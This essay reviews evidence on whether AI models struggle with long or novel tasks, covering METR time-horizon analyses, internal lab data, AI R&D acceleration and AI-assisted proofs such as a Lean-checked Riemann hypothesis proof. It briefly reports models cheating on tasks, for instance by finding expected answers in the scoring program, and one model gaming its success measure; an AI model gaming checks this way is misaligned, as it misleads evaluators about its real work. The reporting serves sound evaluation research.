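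*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times people took to complete the tasks. METR's usual analysis treats each time as exact and ignores people's failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because if three engineers finish a task and a fourth gives up after six hours, the task is probably harder than the three successful times suggest. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which would put the horizon for Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

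The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time should be twice as long, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between one model and the next stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length would change the trend. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. Suppose the measured horizon rose from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If ordinary professionals would need twice as long on the longest tasks, the horizon actually rose to 32 hours, doubling every 3.2 months.

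Nguyen and Fithian questioned a deeper assumption, that doubling a task's length always reduces a model's odds by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that all the models share:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The function f converts the time a task takes a person into its difficulty for an AI, and it can rise faster in some places than in others. Using results from 26 models on the 228 tasks, the researchers found that f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take three. To check this, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. On average, the new curve was more accurate than the standard one on all 12 measures, and much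 of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Some of the apparent progress after GPT-4 came from crossing this range, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models. The growth since 2025 has been above this range, where difficulty did increase with task length.

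Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of software ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

Models can also pass a task by cheating, for instance by finding the expected answer in the scoring program. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. If they miss a case, the estimated horizon will be too long. Longer tasks could make this problem worse, because the model has more chances to cheat and reviewers have more to read.

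None of these objections shows that the growth isn't real, but they make it risky to extrapolate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to the results from the second set. All four fitted the past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data they used, need not get harder at the same rate. Difficulty could stay flat beyond that point, as it does from 2 to 30 minutes, or rise unusually steeply.

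### Do the figures apply outside software?

METR tested the measure in other fields and found similar exponential growth, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A critic writing in Transformer replied that the similar growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests share errors that can't cancel out. Many of the human completion times in those other tests are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them.

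In some fields, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how often models fail at it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between the two for questions about videos, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A time horizon has little meaning in those areas, because a model may fail at a five-minute task and succeed at one that takes three hours. These results also count against a general form of the length claim, because if length were the main obstacle for AI models, it should predict their failures in most kinds of work.

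A chess program is an extreme example of how a system's time horizon can vary by task. It can find moves that a strong player would miss after days of study, so its horizon on chess problems would be very long, but it can't write a letter.

Gains were also fastest where answers are easiest to check automatically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that work whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up similarly. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* examines why models in 2025 could do hour-long software tasks but had not automated many jobs made up of much shorter ones. One reason it gives is that models are unreliable, and an assistant that gets half of its bookings wrong is of little use, however short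 each booking is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons in real research work than METR's trend suggests.

### Why are longer tasks harder for models?

People also fail more often at longer tasks, but the forum post *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* observes that models seem to get worse faster than people do. One explanation is that models get less practice on long tasks, which are harder to create and take more computing time. The post separates this from what makes a long task difficult for a trained model.

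AI systems fail more often at long tasks partly because mistakes accumulate, and partly because models tend to make more errors after reading their own earlier ones, as Sinha and colleagues found. METR similarly wrote in 2025 that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. But long tasks also tend to have different requirements from short ones, some of which have little to do with the number of steps.

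One is taste, which researchers use to mean a sense of which approach is worth pursuing before the results are in. A programmer fixing one failing test knows what success looks like, but one with a week to improve a forecasting system must choose what to measure, which data to trust and which idea to try first. A poor choice on Monday can waste the rest of the week, even if every later step is correct. METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices of this kind on an open-ended research task, where it focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. These observations cover only one model, but a short, fully specified task gives a model little chance to make such mistakes.

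Specialist knowledge can make a task easier or harder for a model than the time it takes a person would suggest. A task may take a person eight hours because they have to learn an unfamiliar programming library, while a model that learned the library during pretraining can start at once. METR reports that agents are faster than people partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. Other tasks take a long time because they depend on knowledge that few people have written down. If such tasks are more common among the long ones, models will do worse on long tasks even if length itself doesn't hurt their performance. METR's results can't separate the effect of length from that of specialist knowledge, because its tasks, unlike those of Sinha and colleagues, differ in both length and subject.

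Long tasks also require an agent to manage its time and resources. Suppose an agent has ten hours to train the most accurate machine-learning model it can, and each full training run takes four, so it has time for two. It should probably test several ideas on small samples, choose one, and keep the second full run in case the first goes wrong. An agent that starts a full run with its first idea may do every step well and still get a poor result. This kind of planning hardly matters on a five-minute task. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish, since a failure for lack of tokens could otherwise look like a lack of ability, but it can't correct for tokens the model wasted. The agents that chose to pause for most of a 72-hour business test were a severe case of poor time management.

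Some of these weaknesses should be easier to remove than others, so it matters which explanation is right. Developers can train a model to budget its time by rewarding the final result under a fixed time limit. Better documents or a search tool may be enough to supply missing knowledge. Taste is probably the hardest to train, because the consequences of a choice appear late and nobody sees what would have happened with a different choice.

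### What the trend does to the length claim

Models still fail more often on longer software tasks, but the length at which they fail half the time has grown from a few minutes in 2023 to about a week in 2026. This growth refutes the prediction that compounding errors would stop language models at tasks of an hour or a day. It is also strong evidence against the claim that planning resists scaling, as far as task length is concerned, because the weakness on long tasks has kept shrinking from one generation to the next. METR's chart of this growth doesn't separate the effects of larger models, more reinforcement learning and better scaffolds.

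The length claim may still hold in a narrower form. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method, which estimates a separate β for each model, with one that gives every model the same β. The shared β predicted results on new tasks better on 11 of the 12 measures. If a shared β is right, progress has moved the whole curve towards longer tasks without making it flatter, so doubling a task's length reduces the newest model's odds of success by the same proportion as it reduced GPT-4's. The shared β may predict better partly because separate values are harder to estimate from a few hundred tasks. But the result fits Hamilton's finding that larger models fail less often but don't become more like people in how they recover.

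Cotra suggests that length may matter less once tasks are long enough. A software project that would take one person a year can nearly always be split into smaller parts, unlike a one-hour debugging job, which can't usefully be divided among several people. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could divide such a project and assign the parts to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because workers benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. It could still work for many software projects, since agents are cheap and can keep far more detailed records than most human teams do.

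The trend provides much less evidence about the novelty claim. METR did not choose its tasks to be unlike anything in the training data, or measure how similar they were. A task can be new in its details and still belong to a very familiar type. Software engineering is among the best-documented kinds of work, and developers have built many training environments for it. Like those environments, METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic test of success. We would expect the horizon to rise whether models were learning to handle unfamiliar situations in general or to carry out familiar kinds of work for longer. To distinguish these explanations, METR would need tasks of equal length that differ in how much similar material the models had seen.

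The trend is hard to extend to the small firm. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings from a 40-hour week. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that length about 20 months after GPT-6 Astra, in the spring of 2028. A team of agents could finish a 2,000-hour software project in a few weeks by working on its parts at the same time and testing each one as they went, but the firm's owner can't hand September's decisions to another agent in March, because they depend on a price cut and a resignation that have not happened yet.

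## Does success on test tasks carry over to work that is hard to check?

Nearly all measurements of how long a task AI models can complete use tasks that a program can check, such as fixing a bug. Decisions such as whether the small firm should cut its prices are much harder to grade.

### Why benchmarks favour clean tasks

Testing one model on METR's second set of tasks takes 1,368 attempts. If an expert needed an hour to judge each attempt, grading them all would take about eight months of full-time work. A program can grade them quickly and by the same standard every time, but someone has to define success before the model starts, in terms that a program can check.

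That excludes a lot of ordinary work. A program can check that a web page loads within a second, but not that customers will trust its content. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and has no measure of success that a program could compute. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's 2025 paper on time horizons lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, scoring is automatic, the agent works alone, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom ruins an attempt, and little changes unless the agent changes it. The firm's difficult year differs from METR's tasks in all five ways.

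METR also found in that paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, but their success improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This suggests that messiness delays progress more than it prevents it. Even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, so this is only indirect evidence about work that nobody can score.

### The same code, graded in two ways

Having a person grade the same work can reveal what automatic scoring misses. In August 2025, METR compared automatic grading (algorithmic scoring) with human grading (holistic scoring) on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough for the projects to accept without changes. The code often had too few tests of its own, poor documentation or messy formatting.

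The drop from 38% to zero makes the code seem less useful than it was. METR estimated that the attempts that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken. The agent had usually solved the main problem but missed requirements that the tests didn't cover. Most of those requirements are easy to state, and software can check some of them, so developers could train models to meet them. The comparison covers only a few tasks and one model from early 2025. It shows that a benchmark can overstate how much work is ready to use, but it isn't evidence that the agent planned badly.

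### Tasks that test judgement

METR tested judgement more directly in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues used 222 tasks from the earlier set and added 36 harder ones in 12 categories, according to the Russian news report *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026). On well-defined programming and optimisation problems, the researchers often couldn't find an expert who did better than the best models. The models did worse on tasks where nobody could check the answer by running something.

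| Task | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new test of AI abilities | METR researchers' opinion of the design | No design was informative enough to include in the report |
| Score test designs by other models | METR researchers' scores | Scores matched well for weaker models' designs, but were too high for those of equal or stronger models |
| Score critiques of philosophical arguments | Estimated agreement among experts | The best models did better than experts with five minutes, but no public model matched experts with 15 |

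No design from the design task was good enough to use, but the best ones were not far off. This is consistent both with accounts that call the best designs borderline useful and with those that call them not useful at all. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Antipov adds that Claude Opus 5.5 and some other new models came close to an acceptable standard, whereas every model METR had tested a year earlier was clearly unsatisfactory.

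Models kept proposing familiar kinds of test with automatic scoring, even when METR specifically asked for something else. They understood the subject well enough to produce a conventional test, so they probably didn't fail for lack of knowledge. The failure looks more like the mistakes Sotala described in models' fiction, where a common pattern overrode the details of the case. Most published AI tests have automatic scoring, and a model that has learned from them would tend to produce more of the same.

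In the scoring task, Opus 5.5 rated some of GPT-6 Astra's designs about 0.2 higher on average than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. If developers used such a model to grade work that no program can check, training would reward mediocre designs too generously. The error would be largest for the strongest models, whose work is the hardest for people to evaluate.

Philosophy is harder to score because there is no agreed answer. METR therefore compared models with people by measuring how closely each group's ratings matched those of experts. METR (2026) had used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. Agreement is an imperfect standard because experts can share a mistake and a model can be right to disagree with them. The result also depends heavily on the choice of human standard, since the best models look better than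 experts who have five minutes and worse than experts who have 15.

These results fit what METR saw elsewhere. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify, such as rebuilding an existing program or searching for security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, at acting stealthily and at predicting what an adversary would do. The weakness in judgement therefore appears on several tasks, but test design improved within one year, which counts against the idea that the weakness resists scaling.

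### What happens when researchers delegate real work

Data from inside AI companies avoid some of the problems with benchmarks because the tasks are ones people wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company's researchers used coding agents between January and August. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI concluded that it now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

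OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a person stepped in during the work. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An agent that trained a model correctly after a researcher pointed out a fault in the data would count as a success, though it might have failed alone. The figure doesn't show why people stepped in. They may have corrected a bad decision, supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known, or changed their minds about what they wanted.

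OpenAI published further data on 18 November on how often agents finish work without help. On their own, agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though the rate varied widely between types of work. They needed help with, or failed at, the other 54%.

The way tasks enter such data can bias the results in either direction. In the September study, researchers chose which tasks to give an agent. People tend not to delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong, which raises the success rate. But OpenAI reports that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

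OpenAI then used another AI agent to sort the work, estimate how long each task would take a person, and look for evidence of whether the first agent had succeeded. The success rates leave out every task whose outcome remained uncertain. This makes the remaining judgements more trustworthy, but it probably removes much of the work that is hard to check. For example, if a researcher asked for a promising new idea and nobody had tested it yet, the task would be hard to count as a success or a failure. So even these success rates may measure performance on checkable work more than they measure judgement.

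OpenAI also sorted agents' output by type of research activity and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is only weak evidence that agents plan badly, because a decision to abandon a line of research may take one paragraph, while the code for a single experiment takes hundreds of lines. However, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

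### Are real time horizons much shorter than METR's?

Naam used the internal data to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. The comparison uses an 80% success rate and needs each model's time horizon on METR's tasks, but METR had not measured every model. Naam therefore estimated the time horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

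At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also compared the internal data with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, and with the best model available on September 1, which had a horizon of 26.7 hours according to the index.

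| Benchmark or forecast at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon estimated for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| METR horizon estimated for the best model on September 1 | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, meaning that an agent there could complete jobs of that length four times in five. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and argues that benchmarks select for tasks that are tidier than real work.

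Naam's essay lists three criticisms of this comparison, including that the ECI may be the wrong measure. This matters most for the largest ratios. In METR's own results, the best models' 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon has usually been at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. That suggests an 80% horizon of about ten hours instead of 26.7, which would reduce the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 50. The ratio of 33 for the same model is more plausible, since it implies a benchmark horizon of six to seven hours.

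METR's curve fitting can't explain the rest. METR (2026) tried reasonable alternatives to its usual curve. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% but raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%. One reason is that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the usual curve too flat. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A better curve might therefore widen Naam's gap.

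Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could affect the comparison with the best model on September 1, but not the comparison of each company's model with its own estimate. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published anything as detailed, so outsiders can't tell whether its agents do better on real work.

The most serious criticism is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to find a file that somebody has deleted. METR removes broken tasks from its benchmark, but nobody removes them from ordinary work. A few of them can have a surprisingly large effect at an 80% success rate. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed at

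0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 94%

of the possible ones. That means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. In METR's formula, with β at 0.6, the tasks would have to be shorter by

(ln 16 − ln 4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings

The measured 80% horizon would be a fifth as long, even though the agent was just as capable. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach an 80% success rate.

Impossible tasks have much less effect at a 50% success rate, so OpenAI's November figure is a useful check. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should succeed at about 90% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of roughly that length without help. About half of the tasks would have to be impossible to explain the whole difference. That seems too many, particularly since agents finished some of the other 54% with human help. Researchers may not have used their best model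 every time, but a substantial gap probably remains.

The November figure gives less support to Naam's claim that growth is slow. A rise from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9. With β at 0.6, that equals about 1.7 doublings of the horizon since March, or one every four to five months. This is not much slower than METR's trend. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the slope may differ for real work and the mix of tasks was changing. On this evidence, agents are much less reliable in real research than on benchmarks, but they may be improving almost as fast.

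### Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

METR investigated Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data and staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. One might expect AI to have little effect on research if agents could reliably do only short jobs.

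Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were very uncertain.

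The public part of the assessment relies heavily on a graph of benchmark scores over time, which can be interpreted in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and suggested that much of the acceleration could be a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued that a jump alone did not explain the graph, but dprkay's version combines a jump with a smaller acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepted the findings more readily. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible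 cause.

METR's estimate and Naam's argument conflict less than they seem to. Benchmarks supply the public measure of progress, so the doubling is not itself evidence of better judgement. And agents can speed up research a great deal while people make the decisions. If agents take over a share f of the work and do it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

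1 / (1 − f)

Doubling the pace requires agents to take over half of the work, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to between 23% and 67% of the work. The tasks they take over could all be short and well specified. The formula leaves out limits on computing power and the time people spend explaining tasks and checking results, but it shows why a large acceleration doesn't require an agent that can run a long project alone.

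Tests of Anthropic's newer model fit this explanation. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Its main evidence was a strong result on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain.

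### Planning, judgement, context or measurement?

Poor long-term planning is not a good explanation for Naam's ratios. A job that takes a person 12 minutes requires very little planning, so an agent that fails a fifth of such jobs must usually fail for some other reason. The same models complete about half of METR's week-long software tasks, which require far more planning. Planning may matter more in the four-to-eight-hour tasks where people intervened, but OpenAI's figures don't separate planning mistakes from other reasons for intervening.

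Missing context could explain much of the gap, since METR times people who are new to each project. In METR's 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who already knows the project, a task it labels as 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.5 hours. Adjusting for this would reduce the ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7. But the classifier's estimates may be for a less experienced person, in which case the adjustment should be smaller.

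Context also affects the agents themselves. A newcomer who doesn't know that last month's data contain an error can make a sensible plan and still get a useless result. Better notes and access to company records should help, but less so with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which of two managers has to approve a change.

Measurement problems probably account for another large part. Some tasks were impossible, the time estimates were uncertain, and an index was used in place of METR's own results. The benchmark has similar problems at the top of its range, where experts estimated rather than measured the human times for 31 of METR's 36 new tasks. These problems make Naam's exact ratios unreliable, but they don't explain why agents needed help so often.

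The evidence for a weakness in judgement comes mainly from METR's experiments, where lack of context is a less likely explanation for the models' errors. METR told the models what kind of test it wanted, and they still proposed the usual kind. They also overrated work by models as strong as themselves. An agent running the small firm could similarly choose a sales target because it is easy to count, then approve its own plan too readily. If customers stopped trusting the firm, sales would not reflect it until much later.

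## Have AI discoveries refuted the hypothesis?

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, argued in March 2025 that language models could produce plenty of suggestions but couldn't recognise the good ones, and that without help they would pick the right idea no more often than chance. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis described a model's abilities as scattered points, each a problem whose solution is in the training data, surrounded by a small neighbourhood. Such a system would fail at long projects because they grow more complex than the patterns it started with. The essay combines the length, novelty and scaling claims, and much of it is specific enough to test.

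### Scoring a sceptic's forecast

The table compares the essay's main predictions with events up to December 2026. The score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, comes from Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

| Prediction in March 2025 | By December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | They reached 94% by September 2026 | Roughly right, perhaps early |
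| Longer reasoning probably won't lead to "math being solved" | P versus NP and other famous problems are still open, but the Riemann hypothesis is not | Right as worded, but too pessimistic |
| Reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" | Some skills transfer, but judgement is still weaker | Too strong |
| Models up to GPT-6 will bring "nothing paradigm-shifting" | GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games that had defeated earlier models | Wrong about the product of that name |
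| Agents will improve only slowly at staying on course as tasks get complex | The best models finish about half of week-long software tasks | Wrong for software |
| Reports of AI innovations will prove "misleading or cherry-picked" | Proof checkers and outside experts have confirmed several | Wrong for mathematics |
| The current methods will not produce "broad-scope agents" by the 2030s | Not yet due | Open |

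Ruthenis used the name "GPT-6" for a model about 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4, and was mainly predicting what more pretraining would achieve. The GPT-6 that OpenAI released may not be that model, so the prediction about pretraining alone remains untested.

One commenter summarised the evidence that would change Ruthenis's mind as a model finishing Pokémon on its first attempt, solving coding, or making people unnecessary for making decisions. The commenter objected that such a model would already be close to general intelligence, so the list included no intermediate steps. Models have since finished Pokémon using only the screen image, and they write most of the code at leading AI companies, but people still make the important decisions there.

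The essay also argued, as many did in 2025, that language models had produced no original insight. Ruthenis examined three reported counterexamples. In one, the model had mostly gamed the measure of success. In another, scientists had chosen a problem they knew had an easy answer, then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list. In the third, the system wrote research plans that left out the hard part. Any later discovery should be tested against the same objections: the result may not be real, people may have chosen the problem because it was easy, or they may have done the difficult work of selecting the answer.

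### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected such errors to a function that begins

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured that, apart from one simple family, every point where this function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the error in the estimate for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is one million. A zero anywhere else would allow larger errors.

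On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the short announcement in which Alpöge traces the argument to a method of Stepanov's. That method proves a similar statement about finite number systems. It counts points by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts m times, there can be at most d/m points.

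Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge compares finding one to differentiating whole numbers. The solution was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repeat of the zero. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain for a sum over primes up to X should have √X lifts, so a sum over primes up to one million would need 1,000 lifts. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both already in the literature, but nobody had combined them in this way.

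*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, explains how the rest fits together. The chains lead to an upper bound on certain sums over primes, of about

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds at every x in a window from Y to Y^(3/2), and such windows occur however far along the number line one looks. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would leave a trace in these sums that the bound rules out. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry around 1/2, so there can't be a zero on the other side either. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound.

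The timeline in Alpöge's announcement covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. Its first entry is an OpenAI result on a "Stepanov determinant", so the proof seems to have built partly on another company's AI research. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used, as the blog post *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out.

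Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself work on combining two ideas that had already appeared together in a simpler setting, and that he found the right situation in which to try the combination. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's series of dispatches on mathematics and AI, reports that the result seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide, unlike other recent AI results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, similarly relays that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

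### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge released his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as an ordinary paper. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms by fixed rules. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

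A proof that passes a checker may still prove a subtly different statement from the one intended, so the statement needed checking too. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers did this in about a day. Experts had already vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs of their own soundness.

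Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks with the help of an AI coding agent. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. By 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities had full confidence in the proof, though nobody could yet explain it from beginning to end.

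Checking of this kind answers Ruthenis's first objection, that an apparent success may not be real. It also explains how such a long argument could hold together. Maier reports that the archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Suppose a model got each one right 99.99% of the time, with nothing to catch its mistakes. The chance that all were right would be

0.9999^819,000

or less than one in 10^35. Lean can reject a faulty lemma at once and let the model try again. The proof is therefore no evidence that models can work through hundreds of thousands of unchecked steps.

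But Lean can only check whether a lemma is true, not whether it will help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician can spend years proving true but useless lemmas. Choosing which lemmas to pursue takes the kind of judgement that Ruthenis thought models lacked. In his account, Alpöge gives Claude much of the credit for these choices, though he made some of the most important early ones himself.

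Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers a result that OpenAI obtained in October, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1, which need not be 1/2. Human experts have worked through this proof and found ideas they can follow, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. This makes it better evidence of insight than a proof that only a computer has checked.

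A computer check can also certify a different argument from the one people read. In September, OpenAI published a 166-page proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate the paper into Lean, and notes that OpenAI verified its proof there in 17 hours. Torres cites a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands because the kernel accepted the Lean proof, but the check doesn't guarantee that the published explanation is right. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no published prose version.

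### A record set with an old method

The 2026 records for elliptic curves required much less invention. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

y² = x³ + 17

Mathematicians look for rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. The points (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) are on this curve. The straight line through them is y = x + 5, and it crosses the curve again at another rational point, (4, 9). Repeating such steps produces more and more points. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, and for this curve it is 2.

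No one knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large, so mathematicians compete to find curves with high ones. They took 18 years to raise the record from at least 28 to at least 29, which they reached in August 2024. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days in September 2026. They used an unreleased version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, but they already knew the field well.

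Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) traces the method to work by Noam Elkies in 2006. Elkies chose a higher-dimensional shape whose slices are elliptic curves with many independent points, then searched for slices with even more. In October, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32. Quanta describes the searches behind these records as AI-assisted.

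Anyone can check such a record. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), an entry in an online table of records, lists the curve's equation and 32 points. A computer can check that each point satisfies the equation, then use the points to calculate a 32-by-32 table of numbers. If the table's determinant is not zero, the points are independent. Proving that the curve has no further independent points is harder. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's social media account, notes that the rank is exactly 32 only if two standard conjectures hold.

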